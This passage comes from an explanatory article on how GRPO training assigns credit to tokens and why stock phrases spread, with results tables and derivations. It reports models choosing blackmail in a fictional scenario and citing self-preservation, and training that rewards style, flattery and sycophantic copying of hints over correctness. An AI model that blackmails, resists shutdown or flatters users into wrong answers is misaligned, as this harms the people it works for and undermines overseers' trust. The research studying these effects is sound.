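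When the update used successes alone, most of the boost went to template and formatting tokens, such as symbols and determiners. GRPO shifted the boost towards nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link steps of reasoning. Cancellation would produce this shift, because template tokens appear in almost every response, right or wrong.

The comparison shows how much of each update goes into wording that has nothing to do with success, and in a finite run some of these changes will accidentally persist. It does not show that training on successes would fill later responses with templates. The researchers measured the same tokens that had produced the update, and when every advantage is positive or zero, each token's own term can only raise its probability. On average, training only on right answers leaves a neutral habit at the rate it already had among those answers.

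### Whether the boosted tokens are better

A filter could remove shared tokens and still leave useless ones. To check for this, Cheng and colleagues estimated the value of individual tokens. They cut a response off right after a chosen token, had the model complete it 256 times, and then did the same from just before the token. The difference in success rates understates the token's value, because the model often generates the same token anyway when it starts from just before it. To correct for this, they divided the difference by one minus the token's probability. For example, suppose a token has a probability of 80 percent, and the success rate is 60 percent starting after it and 58 percent starting before it. The token's estimated value is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1, which is the gap between the 60 percent success rate with the token and the 50 percent success rate with the alternatives.

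Tokens that GRPO boosted had higher average values than tokens it suppressed, in both correct and incorrect responses. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because it means some useful tokens in failed responses gain probability despite a negative advantage. The gap is small, on the order of thousandths of a point of success probability, but it widened when the researchers repeated the update on the same batch. It also grew as they raised the batch size from 16 to 96 and the number of responses per prompt from 1 to 8.

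### When cancellation weakens

The pushes on shared wording cancel only when right and wrong responses to the same prompt are in the same update. Training software often separates them, because it collects a large batch of responses, splits it at random into mini-batches and updates the weights after each. Two right answers to a question might end up in one mini-batch and the two wrong answers in the next. The advantages in each mini-batch then don't sum to zero, so shared wording gets a full push up and later a full push down. The second push doesn't exactly undo the first, because the weights have already changed. When Cheng and colleagues deliberately sorted mini-batches into right and wrong responses, performance dropped substantially.

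The comparison also works less well when a batch contains very few right answers or very few wrong ones, because there is little to compare. Under these conditions, the gap in value between boosted and suppressed tokens shrank and sometimes turned negative, meaning the update favoured the worse tokens.

The researchers tried two remedies. One keeps all responses to a prompt in the same mini-batch. The other waits until a batch has enough right and wrong responses before updating, which means discarding some of them. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three of Alibaba's open Qwen models:

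| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Prompts kept together | Rewards balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The largest gain came on a model whose ordinary training run collapsed, so much of that gain comes from avoiding the collapse. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points, but its score on the 2025 AIME, a hard American school competition, fell slightly. The experiments cover only mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Results could differ with a reward model that scores style, because a phrase that raises the score would appear more often in responses with a higher advantage, and cancellation would not remove its credit.

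### Errors inside successful responses

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, describe a problem that seems to contradict this picture. A model can write something false or garbled, then correct or ignore the error and still reach the right answer. GRPO gives the error the same positive advantage as the sound reasoning. They call this positive-credit contamination. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in the successful responses of a small Qwen model during its first 50 updates. Claude marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint they examined.

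Their remedy, Tail-Aware Credit Calibration or TACO, reduces the positive credit of tokens that are surprisingly unlikely in their context. It compares a token's probability $p$ with the entropy $H$ of the model's prediction. Entropy measures how undecided the model is:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$$

It is zero when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. TACO's risk score simplifies to

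$$r = \log \alpha - H - \log p$$

where $\alpha$ is normally 0.01. If $r$ is above zero, TACO multiplies the token's positive advantage by $1 - \lambda(1 - e^{-r})$, with $\lambda$ normally 0.9. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.1 percent. If the model was almost certain of something else, the token keeps 19 percent of its credit. If the model was as undecided as between ten equally likely tokens, the same token keeps all of it, because an unlikely choice is less suspicious there. TACO leaves negative advantages alone.

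TACO raised average scores across eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.2 points over GRPO on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, with three runs each. When the researchers trained the two smaller models for twice as long, GRPO's AIME accuracy levelled off and then declined, while TACO's kept rising. Scores also depended on which tokens had their credit reduced. On the smallest model, TACO averaged 31.7, compared with 29.8 when it used probability without entropy and 27.0 when it reduced the credit of randomly chosen tokens by the same amounts. Removing all credit from risky tokens gave 29.1.

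One rewarded response reached the right answer after a broken table, corrupted mathematical terms and a stretch of Korean. TACO reduced the credit for much of this faulty text. The response also contains "You're absolutely right", which Lou and colleagues don't list among the faults. TACO targets accidents, not verbal habits like this one. Once a stock phrase has begun, each of its words is predictable, so by TACO's formula it keeps full credit.

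### Why both findings can be true

Cancellation depends on a token appearing in both right and wrong responses. "Therefore" appears in many of each, so its updates partly offset each other. A stray Korean word may appear only once in a batch, in a right response, with no identical token in a wrong response to offset it. Its update is also large because the word is improbable. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports that the size of a token's gradient grows roughly in proportion to one minus its probability. Cheng and colleagues' finding is about the average value of boosted tokens, which can be good even if a few thousand of those tokens are errors.

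Contamination also doesn't necessarily make errors more common over a whole run. If a slip is harmless, the rare large pushes towards it are offset, on average, by many small pushes towards other tokens. If it sometimes leads to wrong answers, the average push is away from it. Lou and colleagues counted errors that received positive credit, but they didn't measure whether updates made those errors more likely. Contamination therefore looks like an especially harmful kind of noise that occasionally causes large pushes in the wrong direction.

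TACO reduces this noise but introduces a bias. A risky but harmless token that leads to right and wrong answers equally often would normally get +1 and −1 in equal measure. With TACO it gets +0.19 and −1, an average of about −0.4, so training makes it rarer still. That bias is probably worth accepting for stray Korean words, but some unlikely tokens are useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found "Wait", "But", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" among a model's least probable tokens, where they often mark a change of approach. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that excluding low-probability tokens from training harmed performance. TACO's allowance for entropy protects some of these words, and Lou and colleagues found that a stricter setting, with $\alpha$ at 0.1, hurt performance early in training.

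### A minority of tokens does most of the work

The coupling formula gives confident predictions almost no influence, which suggests that training might work without them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had already tried this in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They measured the entropy at more than a million tokens of a Qwen model's mathematical reasoning. Over half had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the next token was practically certain, and only 20 percent were above 0.672, about as uncertain as a coin toss. The uncertain tokens were often words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", while the certain ones were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Wang and colleagues called the uncertain ones forking tokens because a different choice there can send the reasoning down another path.

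Wang and colleagues then trained models with DAPO, a version of GRPO with several changes for stability, on only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 70.7 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.6 when trained on all tokens. The 14-billion model gained 3.0 points and the 8-billion model gained 0.5. Training on the other 80 percent of tokens gave much worse results. They concluded that high-entropy tokens account for nearly all of the gains in reasoning.

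*CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured the concentration directly. At each position, it considered how much the chance of a right answer varies with the choice of the next token. This variance, called the forking value, is the variance of the token's exact advantage. Exact advantages at different positions are uncorrelated, so the expected forking values along a response add up to the variance of the reward, $V(1-V)$, where $V$ is the chance of success. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, this total is 0.25.

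Zhao and colleagues estimated the shares by trying several next tokens at sampled positions and letting the model finish each response. In right answers, the 10 percent of tokens with the highest entropy had half of the forking value, and the top 20 percent had 68 percent. In wrong answers, the top 20 percent had 63 percent. A minority of tokens therefore accounts for most of the effect on the outcome, but about a third comes from the other 80 percent.

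### Later tests of the high-entropy result

The benefit of training on the top 20 percent has been less consistent. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough*, repeated the comparison over three runs and found an advantage in written mathematics. The selection matters, because training on a random 20 percent of tokens scored only 16.4 on the 2024 AIME, well below training on either the top 20 percent or all tokens. The advantage disappeared for questions about images. Tokens that report what is in a picture tend to have low entropy, because the picture largely determines them, so selecting by entropy drops many of them. Lou and colleagues used the method as a baseline and found almost no difference on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which fits Wang and colleagues' observation that larger models gain more.

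| Test | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 32B model, six mathematics benchmarks | 66.6 | 70.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8B model, same benchmarks | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Jin and colleagues, 7B model, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 21.4 |
| Jin and colleagues, 7B model, five image benchmarks | 56.5 | 56.2 |
| Lou and colleagues, 1.7B model, eight benchmarks | 28.6 | 28.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 8B model, AIME 2024, top 20% of the batch | 24.4 | 19.3 |
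| Zhao and colleagues, 8B model, AIME 2024, top 20% of each response | 24.4 | 32.2 |

The last two rows differ only in how the researchers picked the tokens. When they ranked all the tokens in a batch together, long, uncertain responses, which were mostly wrong, kept most of their tokens, while short, confident, correct responses lost most of theirs. This left less credit from correct responses to cancel the blame from wrong ones. Ranking the tokens within each response avoided this. Each of these two results comes from a single run. Wang and colleagues' own training script, which also ranks across the batch, scored 30.2 in the same study, so other settings evidently matter too.

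High entropy also doesn't guarantee that a choice matters. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model undecided between "company" and "company's", where entropy is high but the choice makes no difference to the answer. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens used to plan the next step have high entropy, but fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens are used for planning. Many of the rest are variations in phrasing. Cheng and colleagues likewise found the largest gap in value between boosted and suppressed tokens when they included the top 40 percent by entropy, not just the most uncertain few.

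Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separated uncertainty about connectives and formatting from uncertainty about content. In small models trained on mathematics or on the output of a reasoning model, connectives and formatting accounted for 26 to 41 percent of the positions in the top 20 percent by entropy. In one model, the choice of connective carried more than one bit of information about the next content word, so these words are not always empty. But a rule that keeps only high-entropy tokens doesn't distinguish a "however" that changes the argument from one that adds nothing to it. Similarly, if a model is uncertain whether to begin a sentence with a hedge such as "It's important to note", the first token of the hedge has high entropy and keeps its full share of credit, while the rule discards the predictable words that follow.

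## What it means for a phrase to earn its reward

Whether a phrase such as a hedge earns its reward depends on whether it is meant to raise the score or to make the response better for the reader. With a perfect grader, these would be the same. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) explains that real reward models may score a longer or more confident response higher even when it is less correct, so training can produce responses that score better without being more correct.

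Let $R$ be the score of a response and $U$ its real value to the reader. The effects of a phrase are then

$$\Delta_R = \mathbb{E}[R(\text{with}) - R(\text{without})], \qquad \Delta_U = \mathbb{E}[U(\text{with}) - U(\text{without})]$$

Suppose a disclaimer adds 0.3 to a reward model's score but leaves readers no safer or better informed. Then $\Delta_R$ is 0.3 and $\Delta_U$ is zero, so the disclaimer earns its reward only in the first sense. If training makes it more common, it is an unearned habit. A warning that helps readers but doesn't affect the score has a positive $\Delta_U$ and a $\Delta_R$ of zero, so the reward doesn't help preserve it.

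### Causing a good score and accompanying one

Some phrases become common without earning their reward in either sense. The behavioural selection model, a way of predicting what reinforcement learning will produce, treats training as selection among tendencies, where a tendency gains influence if the behaviour it produces leads to updates that strengthen it. A phrase may be selected because it raises the score, or only because it appears alongside something else that does. For example, an easy question may lead to both a right answer and a cheerful closing line. The closing line then appears with high scores, but adding it to a wrong answer would not raise the score.

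*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) contains a clear case of accompaniment. Its method, trained on a reward for right answers, made 5,602 tokens less likely, including fragments such as "ime" (from "time" and "prime") and "reet" (from "street"). The fragments did no harm, but the words containing them tended to come before worse continuations.

Causes are easier to test in language models than in most systems, because what a model writes next depends only on the text so far. If you force a token that the model might have chosen anyway, it continues just as if it had chosen that token itself. So when the prompt and preceding text are held fixed, the phrase causes any difference in average score between responses that have it at that point and responses that don't. Across different prompts, the difference may only reflect how easy the questions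 were.

A phrase can become common in at least seven ways, and several can operate at once.

| How the phrase became common | Result that would support this |
|---|---|
| It helps the reader | Readers understand more or act more safely with it |
| It helps the model write a better continuation | Forbidding it and resampling the rest makes responses worse |
| The grader favours it | Adding it to a finished response raises the score, but other graders see no improvement |
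| It accompanies good answers | Its overall rate rises, but its rate after the same preceding text does not |
| It gained by luck | Its rate rises after the same preceding text without any effect on the score, and repeated runs favour different phrases |
| Training rewarded it on some prompts and it spread to others | Leaving those prompts out of training prevents the rise elsewhere |
| The model copied it from example responses | It was already common before reinforcement learning, and removing it from the examples removes the habit |

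### Deleting the phrase and rescoring

The simplest way to test whether a phrase earns its reward is to delete it from a finished response and score the response again. This works well for a self-contained sentence at the end. Removing a hedge from within a sentence requires rewriting the sentence, which usually changes other things too.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors when asked to change only some other trait. Suppose a disclaimer adds 0.2 to the score, typing errors subtract 0.5, and a response with both scores 1.0. A rewrite that removes the disclaimer also fixes the errors, so it scores 1.3, and the disclaimer seems to lower the score by 0.3. *RATE* corrects for this by rewriting the rewrite to put the disclaimer back. The second rewrite, also free of errors, scores 1.5, and the 0.2 difference between the rewrites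 is the disclaimer's true effect.

The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions and that the effects of those changes add to the effect of the disclaimer. Removing a disclaimer from answers that have one can also give a very different result from adding it to answers that don't, because a warning might raise the reward for an answer about a drug dose but have no effect on the reward for a recipe.

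### Where deletion misleads

Deleting a phrase leaves the rest of the response unchanged, so this test misses any phrase that affects the answer through what the model writes next. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked a model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model started by counting four bits for each of the five digits, which would have given 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it switched to converting the number to decimal, which gave 419,430 and eventually the right answer, 19. The answer isn't 20 because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. If you delete the thirteenth sentence from the finished response, the answer is still 19 and a checker gives the same score. But if the model had never written that sentence, it would probably have answered 20.

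Bogdan and colleagues measured this by resampling, as Cheng and colleagues did for single tokens. They compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept a sentence and 100 that left it out, excluding any that replaced it with a sentence of similar meaning. Across 20 responses to ten mathematics problems, sentences containing plans or doubts had more effect than sentences containing calculations. When they instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations seemed to matter most, and the thirteenth sentence in the example looked unimportant.

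Tests that stop the model early could miss the effect of a plan. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls a reasoning step "decorative" if it has little effect on the model's answer, which it measures by altering the step and asking the model to answer at that point. A plan could look decorative on this test because the model has not yet carried it out.

Resampling can also underestimate a phrase's effect, because the model may write the same thing later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that after researchers removed an important step, the model could still recover the answer from other steps. To avoid this underestimate, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, kept resampling until a sentence's meaning no longer appeared anywhere in the continuation. They applied this to models that decided to blackmail someone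 in a fictional scenario. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", read like reasons for the decision, but they disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed it. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

### Forcing or forbidding a phrase

The wording of the replacement also matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the models' reasoning. Handwritten sentences had very little effect on whether the models chose blackmail, whereas sentences with the same meaning that the model had itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. A handwritten "It depends on your situation" could likewise fail to change an answer just because it doesn't fit the surrounding text.

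Another approach is to make certain words impossible to write. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) did this with words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned a longer list and compared it with a list of random words. These are the percentages of first answers that were right:

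| Model and test | No ban | Reflection words banned | Random words banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.0 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.1 |
| 7B, GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 75.6 | 74.6 |

The larger model mostly did as well or better without the reflection words, while the smaller one did worse at mathematics. Both often kept checking their work using different words. In one response, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding" and reread the problem. So the words are often unnecessary even where the checking is useful. The test is rather crude, though, because the list also included "I", "we" and "Let", and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response may have favoured anything that made the model finish sooner.

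### Comparing rates before and after training

These tests measure what a phrase does now, but finding out how it became common requires earlier versions of the model. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from models that hardly used the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed very rare in 17 of them. By contrast, 13 of 14 such models started using it after developers trained them on written-out reasoning. In the open model OLMo-3, the word's frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning whose data included reasoning examples.

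Copying explains where the word came from, but not what happened next. Reinforcement learning raised OLMo-3's rate from about 5 to about 12.7 per 1,000 tokens. To see whether the extra uses still meant anything, Kou and colleagues controlled the preceding text. They gave the model correct reasoning steps, or the same steps with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. From the rate after errors, $H$, and the rate after correct steps, $F$, they calculated

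$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion to a position on a bell curve. A word that appears equally often in both cases has a $d'$ of zero.

| | After an error | After correct steps | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

The word "wait" became a better sign of an error, although the model also wrote it more often when nothing was wrong. The preceding text was the same before and after training, so a change in the kind of text the model writes can't explain the rise. This test doesn't measure whether "wait" led to a correction. Measuring that would require resampling.

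### Comparing graders

If a phrase raises one grader's score and not another's, at least one of the scores reflects something other than quality. Liu and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses in which style conflicted with the human preference. One based on Mistral-7B matched the human preference only 20.3 percent of the time. They then edited its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score, to make it less sensitive to traits such as length and confidence. Agreement rose to 56.1 percent.

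They also trained language models with GRPO, using either the original or the edited reward model. According to a separate grader, Claude Sonnet 5, training with the edited model led to less needless length and flattery, while the quality of the responses stayed about the same. Both training runs gave the same credit to every token in a response, so the difference must have come from the reward model.

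A second grader can be wrong too. When Kou and colleagues had a language model label sentences in which OLMo-3 revised its reasoning, the share of such sentences appeared to fall from 26.0 to 12.9 percent over training. Human experts who labelled the same sentences found a rise from 1.3 to 15.9 percent, and a different language model also found a rise. Graders that learned from similar preferences may share a bias, so agreement between them is weak evidence.

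### Four hard cases

Deleting "Let me check that" before a calculation is an almost useless test of whether the sentence earned its reward. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same score without it, even if the sentence prompted the model to find an error. Forbidding the exact words isn't enough either, because the model can announce the check differently. The test has to prevent the check itself and compare the resampled answers. If accuracy falls only when the check disappears, the check earns the reward, regardless of the words that introduce it.

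"It depends on your situation" may lead the model to ask a necessary question or explain how the answer differs between cases, or it may precede the same generic advice the model would have given anyway. Resampling with and without the phrase shows which happens. Kou and colleagues' error test suggests another check, which is to ask a question with an important detail missing and then ask it again with the detail included. The phrase should become much less common in the second version if it is useful, and stay about as common if it is an empty habit.

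If a medical disclaimer comes at the very end of a response, deleting it is enough to measure its whole effect on the score, because no text follows it. At the start of a response, the disclaimer could also change the advice that follows, so it needs the resampling test as well. Finding out whether the disclaimer helps readers would take a study of what people do after reading the advice, such as whether they notice a dangerous interaction or put off seeing a doctor.

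An apology after a user's correction is harder to judge because it is polite but also affects what the model writes next. It may simply accompany the corrected answer when the user is right, but it may make the model more likely to abandon a right answer when the user is wrong. An apology could therefore raise the reward model's score and please some readers while making the information worse. The test should include both kinds of correction and compare the answers with and without the apology.

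### Superstition in pigeons

People sometimes compare unearned habits to superstitions, after an experiment with pigeons. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described giving hungry birds food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight developed a clear ritual. One turned counter-clockwise, another thrust its head into a corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums. Skinner's explanation was that each bird happened to be doing something when the food arrived, which made it more likely to repeat the action and so to be doing it when food came again. After the food stopped, one bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it quit. When it was later retrained, it developed a different ritual.

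In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure and recorded what the birds did in each second between feedings. Four pigeons received food regardless of their behaviour, and all four eventually settled on pecking just before the food arrived. At first, three of them had mostly kept their heads in the food opening, and this was what they were most often doing when food came. If accidental pairing strengthened behaviour, that habit should have persisted, but it disappeared abruptly.

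Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that reinforcement only selects from behaviour that other processes, such as instinct and past experience, produce. They compared Skinner's explanation to breeding white mice for 20 generations without selecting for colour, then crediting "accidental selection" for the white mice that result. They accepted that chance could have a temporary effect, but doubted that it could explain a lasting one. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) described these two accounts as the main explanations of the pigeons' behaviour. Skinner stood by the original observation, and in *Upon Further Reflection*, excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, reported repeating it many times and still described the form of the ritual as unpredictable.

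Applied to language models, Skinner's explanation predicts that repeated runs from the same starting model should produce different stock phrases, depending on which ones happened to appear in rewarded responses. Staddon and Simmelhag's predicts that repeated runs should favour the same phrases, most of which the starting model should already use. In the behavioural selection model, the outcome depends both on what training selects and on what the language model already tended to do.

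Kou and colleagues' results mostly support Staddon and Simmelhag's view, because "wait" rarely became common where it had been absent. But the starting model doesn't fully determine the outcome. After 400 steps from the same OLMo-3 starting model, one training recipe had raised the rate of "wait" to 1.58 times its original level, while another had lowered it to 0.81 times. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught a small model to use "wait" 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and reinforcement learning then eliminated the word. OLMo-3's developers released only one run of their recipe, so the rise it produced could still be partly due to chance. Repeating the run several times with different random samples would test that.

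Feeding a pigeon regardless of what it does can reinforce a chance behavior, but the equivalent in GRPO, giving every response the same reward, produces no update. GRPO can change a phrase's probability by chance only when rewards differ for some other reason, such as whether the answer is right. The pigeon's hopping faded when the food stopped, but when rewards stop differing, there is no update and the phrase's probability stays where it was.

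## Phrases that spread because they accompany success

Selection can spread a trait that nobody selected for, even when chance plays no part. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues use the foxes to illustrate what they call trait hitchhiking in language models. Training for correct answers could similarly make a stock phrase more common if the phrase tends to appear in correct responses.

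But a model can usually write the same answer without the phrase, whereas a fox's ears come with the rest of the animal. Much of the evidence for hitchhiking depends on this difference.

### Deriving the Price equation

The earlier covariance formula for the rise in disclaimers is one part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. Soubki and colleagues derive the whole equation for a model in training.

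Let $P$ be the probability of a prompt together with a response before an update, and $P'$ its probability afterwards. Their ratio is $\omega = P'/P$. Let $s$ be the amount of some trait in the response, as measured before the update, and $s'$ the amount as measured afterwards. The trait's average level before the update is $T = \mathbb{E}_P[s]$. The change in that level is

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}_{P'}[s'] - \mathbb{E}_P[s] = \mathbb{E}_P[\omega s'] - \mathbb{E}_P[s]$$

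because weighting each old response by $\omega$ gives the same average as sampling from the new model. Writing $s'$ as $s + \Delta s$ gives

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}_P[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}_P[s] + \mathbb{E}_P[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The new probabilities sum to 1, so the average of $\omega$ is 1, and the first two terms are exactly the covariance of $\omega$ and $s$:

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}_P(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}_P[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

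The only assumption is that the update doesn't create responses that previously had zero probability.

The covariance is called the selection term, and the other part the transmission term. The transmission term is zero for a phrase, but it matters for traits inside the model. Suppose researchers measure flattery by how far the model's internal state points in a certain direction. If training changes the direction in which the model represents flattery, the same text can get a different score.

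### The equation holds whatever the cause

The equation doesn't include the reward, so a spreading phrase produces a positive covariance whether the grader favors it, it gained by luck, or it only accompanies right answers. Soubki and colleagues define a hitchhiker as a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target and whose covariance, averaged over training, isn't zero. This definition includes phrases that spread by luck as well as those that accompany right answers.

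Soubki and colleagues' other animal example shows how easily the causes get mixed up. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long. In 1982 Malte Andersson trimmed some males' tails and glued the feathers onto others, and the males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. Soubki and colleagues treat the tail as a hitchhiker because lengthening it artificially doesn't make a bird fitter. But if the female is the grader, the tail raises the score by itself, so it is more like a phrase the grader favours.

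A standard identity, the law of total covariance, separates accompaniment from some of the other causes. With $R$ as the reward,

$$\text{Cov}(\omega, s) = \text{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[\omega \mid R],\, \mathbb{E}[s \mid R]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(\omega, s \mid R)\big]$$

The first part is the change that comes from the model writing more right responses, with the phrase's rates among right and wrong responses held at their old values. The second part is the change that comes from changes in those two rates. In the disclaimer example, the whole 16-percentage-point rise belongs to the first part. If training had also raised the disclaimer's rate among right responses from 80 to 90 percent, the total rise would have been 25 points, 9 of them in the second part.

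The split is more reliable when it compares responses to the same question. Otherwise, if accuracy improves mostly on geometry questions, and the model's geometry answers usually end with a certain phrase, that phrase will become more common among right answers overall even if it is no more common among right answers to any single question.

### A simulation in which traits cannot be dropped

In the toy simulation described earlier, all 16 responses to a prompt were equally likely at the start. Each response had a hidden quality $z$, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its chance of earning the reward rose with $z$. A response had the trait if

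$$\mu + \gamma z + \sqrt{1 - \gamma^2}\;\xi > 0$$

where $\xi$ is random noise. The number $\mu$ sets how common the trait is at first, and $\gamma$ sets how closely it follows quality. GRPO ran for 2,000 updates, each with 64 prompts and 8 responses per prompt, and the researchers repeated each setting five times.

Suppose $\mu = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so that half of all responses have the trait. The best of 16 responses is typically about 1.77 standard deviations above average, and a response that good has the trait about 85 percent of the time. A policy that learned to always pick the best response would raise the trait's frequency from 50 to about 85 percent, even though the trait itself earns no reward. A trait that no response has can't spread, however strongly it would have correlated with quality.

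The Price equation had to match the trait's course throughout, because the researchers could list all 8,192 combinations of prompt and response, and the equation is an identity for a complete list. More usefully, the covariance can be estimated from few samples. With at least 64 sampled responses per update, the estimated total change ended within about half a percentage point of the true one.

Each simulated response, however, is a single action with its own logit, the adjustable number that sets its probability, so the policy cannot keep a response and drop its trait. The trait can spread even when it has no effect on the reward. Suppose two right responses to a prompt differ only in that the first has the trait. The policy picks the first 40 percent of the time and the second 10 percent, and all the others are wrong. The advantages are +1 for right responses and −1 for wrong ones. The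 expected update to each logit is the response's probability times its advantage, which is 0.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second. After a step of size 1, the odds between them go from 4 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1, and the trait's share among right responses grows from 80 to 84 percent.

A language model that first writes the answer and then decides whether to add a phrase has separate probabilities for the two decisions. As derived earlier, the expected push on the second decision is zero, so the phrase's rate after a right answer stays at 80 percent. Real models fall somewhere between these cases because all their decisions share weights. The simulation shows that selecting whole responses can carry a trait along, but not how often this happens to a phrase the model is free to leave out.

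### A small model that learned to follow hints

For a test on real text, Soubki and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four options. In five of the six conditions, the training prompt also contained a guess, such as "My guess is B," which was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the condition. The sixth condition had no guess. The reward depended only on whether the final letter was right. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and 8 responses per question.

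The researchers measured how much a wrong guess in the prompt swayed the model. They asked the model 512 questions twice, each time with a different wrong guess, and recorded how often it chose the first of the two wrong letters. If it chose B in 60 percent of responses when the prompt suggested B, and in 10 percent when the prompt suggested D, the effect was 0.5. A model that ignores guesses scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

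| Guesses right in training | Average reward for always copying | Runs that came to follow almost every wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 2 of 3 |
| No guess given | – | 0 of 3 |

The average change estimated with the Price equation ended within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition.

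Soubki and colleagues call this habit sycophancy and treat it as something that merely accompanied success, since the reward depended only on correctness, but copying the guess can itself produce correct answers. When 90 percent of guesses are right, a model that copies them earns an average reward of 0.9 without doing any arithmetic. The copied letter therefore has a large positive advantage when the model writes it, and even perfect token-level credit would have reinforced it. With four options, a guess that is right 25 percent of the time carries no information, and the habit did not appear under that condition. The most natural reading is that the model learned to copy because copying was rewarded in training, and then kept copying in cases where it led to wrong answers.

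Models trained without guesses learned to answer 99 percent of the questions correctly, which is better than a model can do by copying guesses, even when 90 percent of them are right. GRPO may explain why some runs never reached that accuracy. Once a model copies every guess, its eight responses to a question all give the same letter and receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and there is no update from which the model could learn arithmetic. The copying habit appeared in some runs but not in others with equally reliable guesses, which suggests that chance differences in the questions or the sampled responses help determine which strategy a model learns.

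The experiment suggests that stock phrases that help a model earn reward in training can stop being useful afterwards. For example, a chatbot trained mostly on conversations in which users' corrections are right might learn to open with an apology and give way whenever it is corrected, even when the user is wrong.

### Features that rose and fell with accuracy

In the remaining experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed traits inside a model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into many features. Only a few features are active at once, and some correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers applied an autoencoder with 32,768 features to the thirteenth layer of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, then trained the model on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K.

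Before training, they measured how each feature's strongest activation in a response correlated with the answer being right. They chose the five features with the highest correlations, all about 0.26, the five with the lowest, between −0.40 and −0.37, and five with correlations near zero. To eliminate the transmission term, they trained only the layers after the one containing these features, so a given text always produced the same feature activations.

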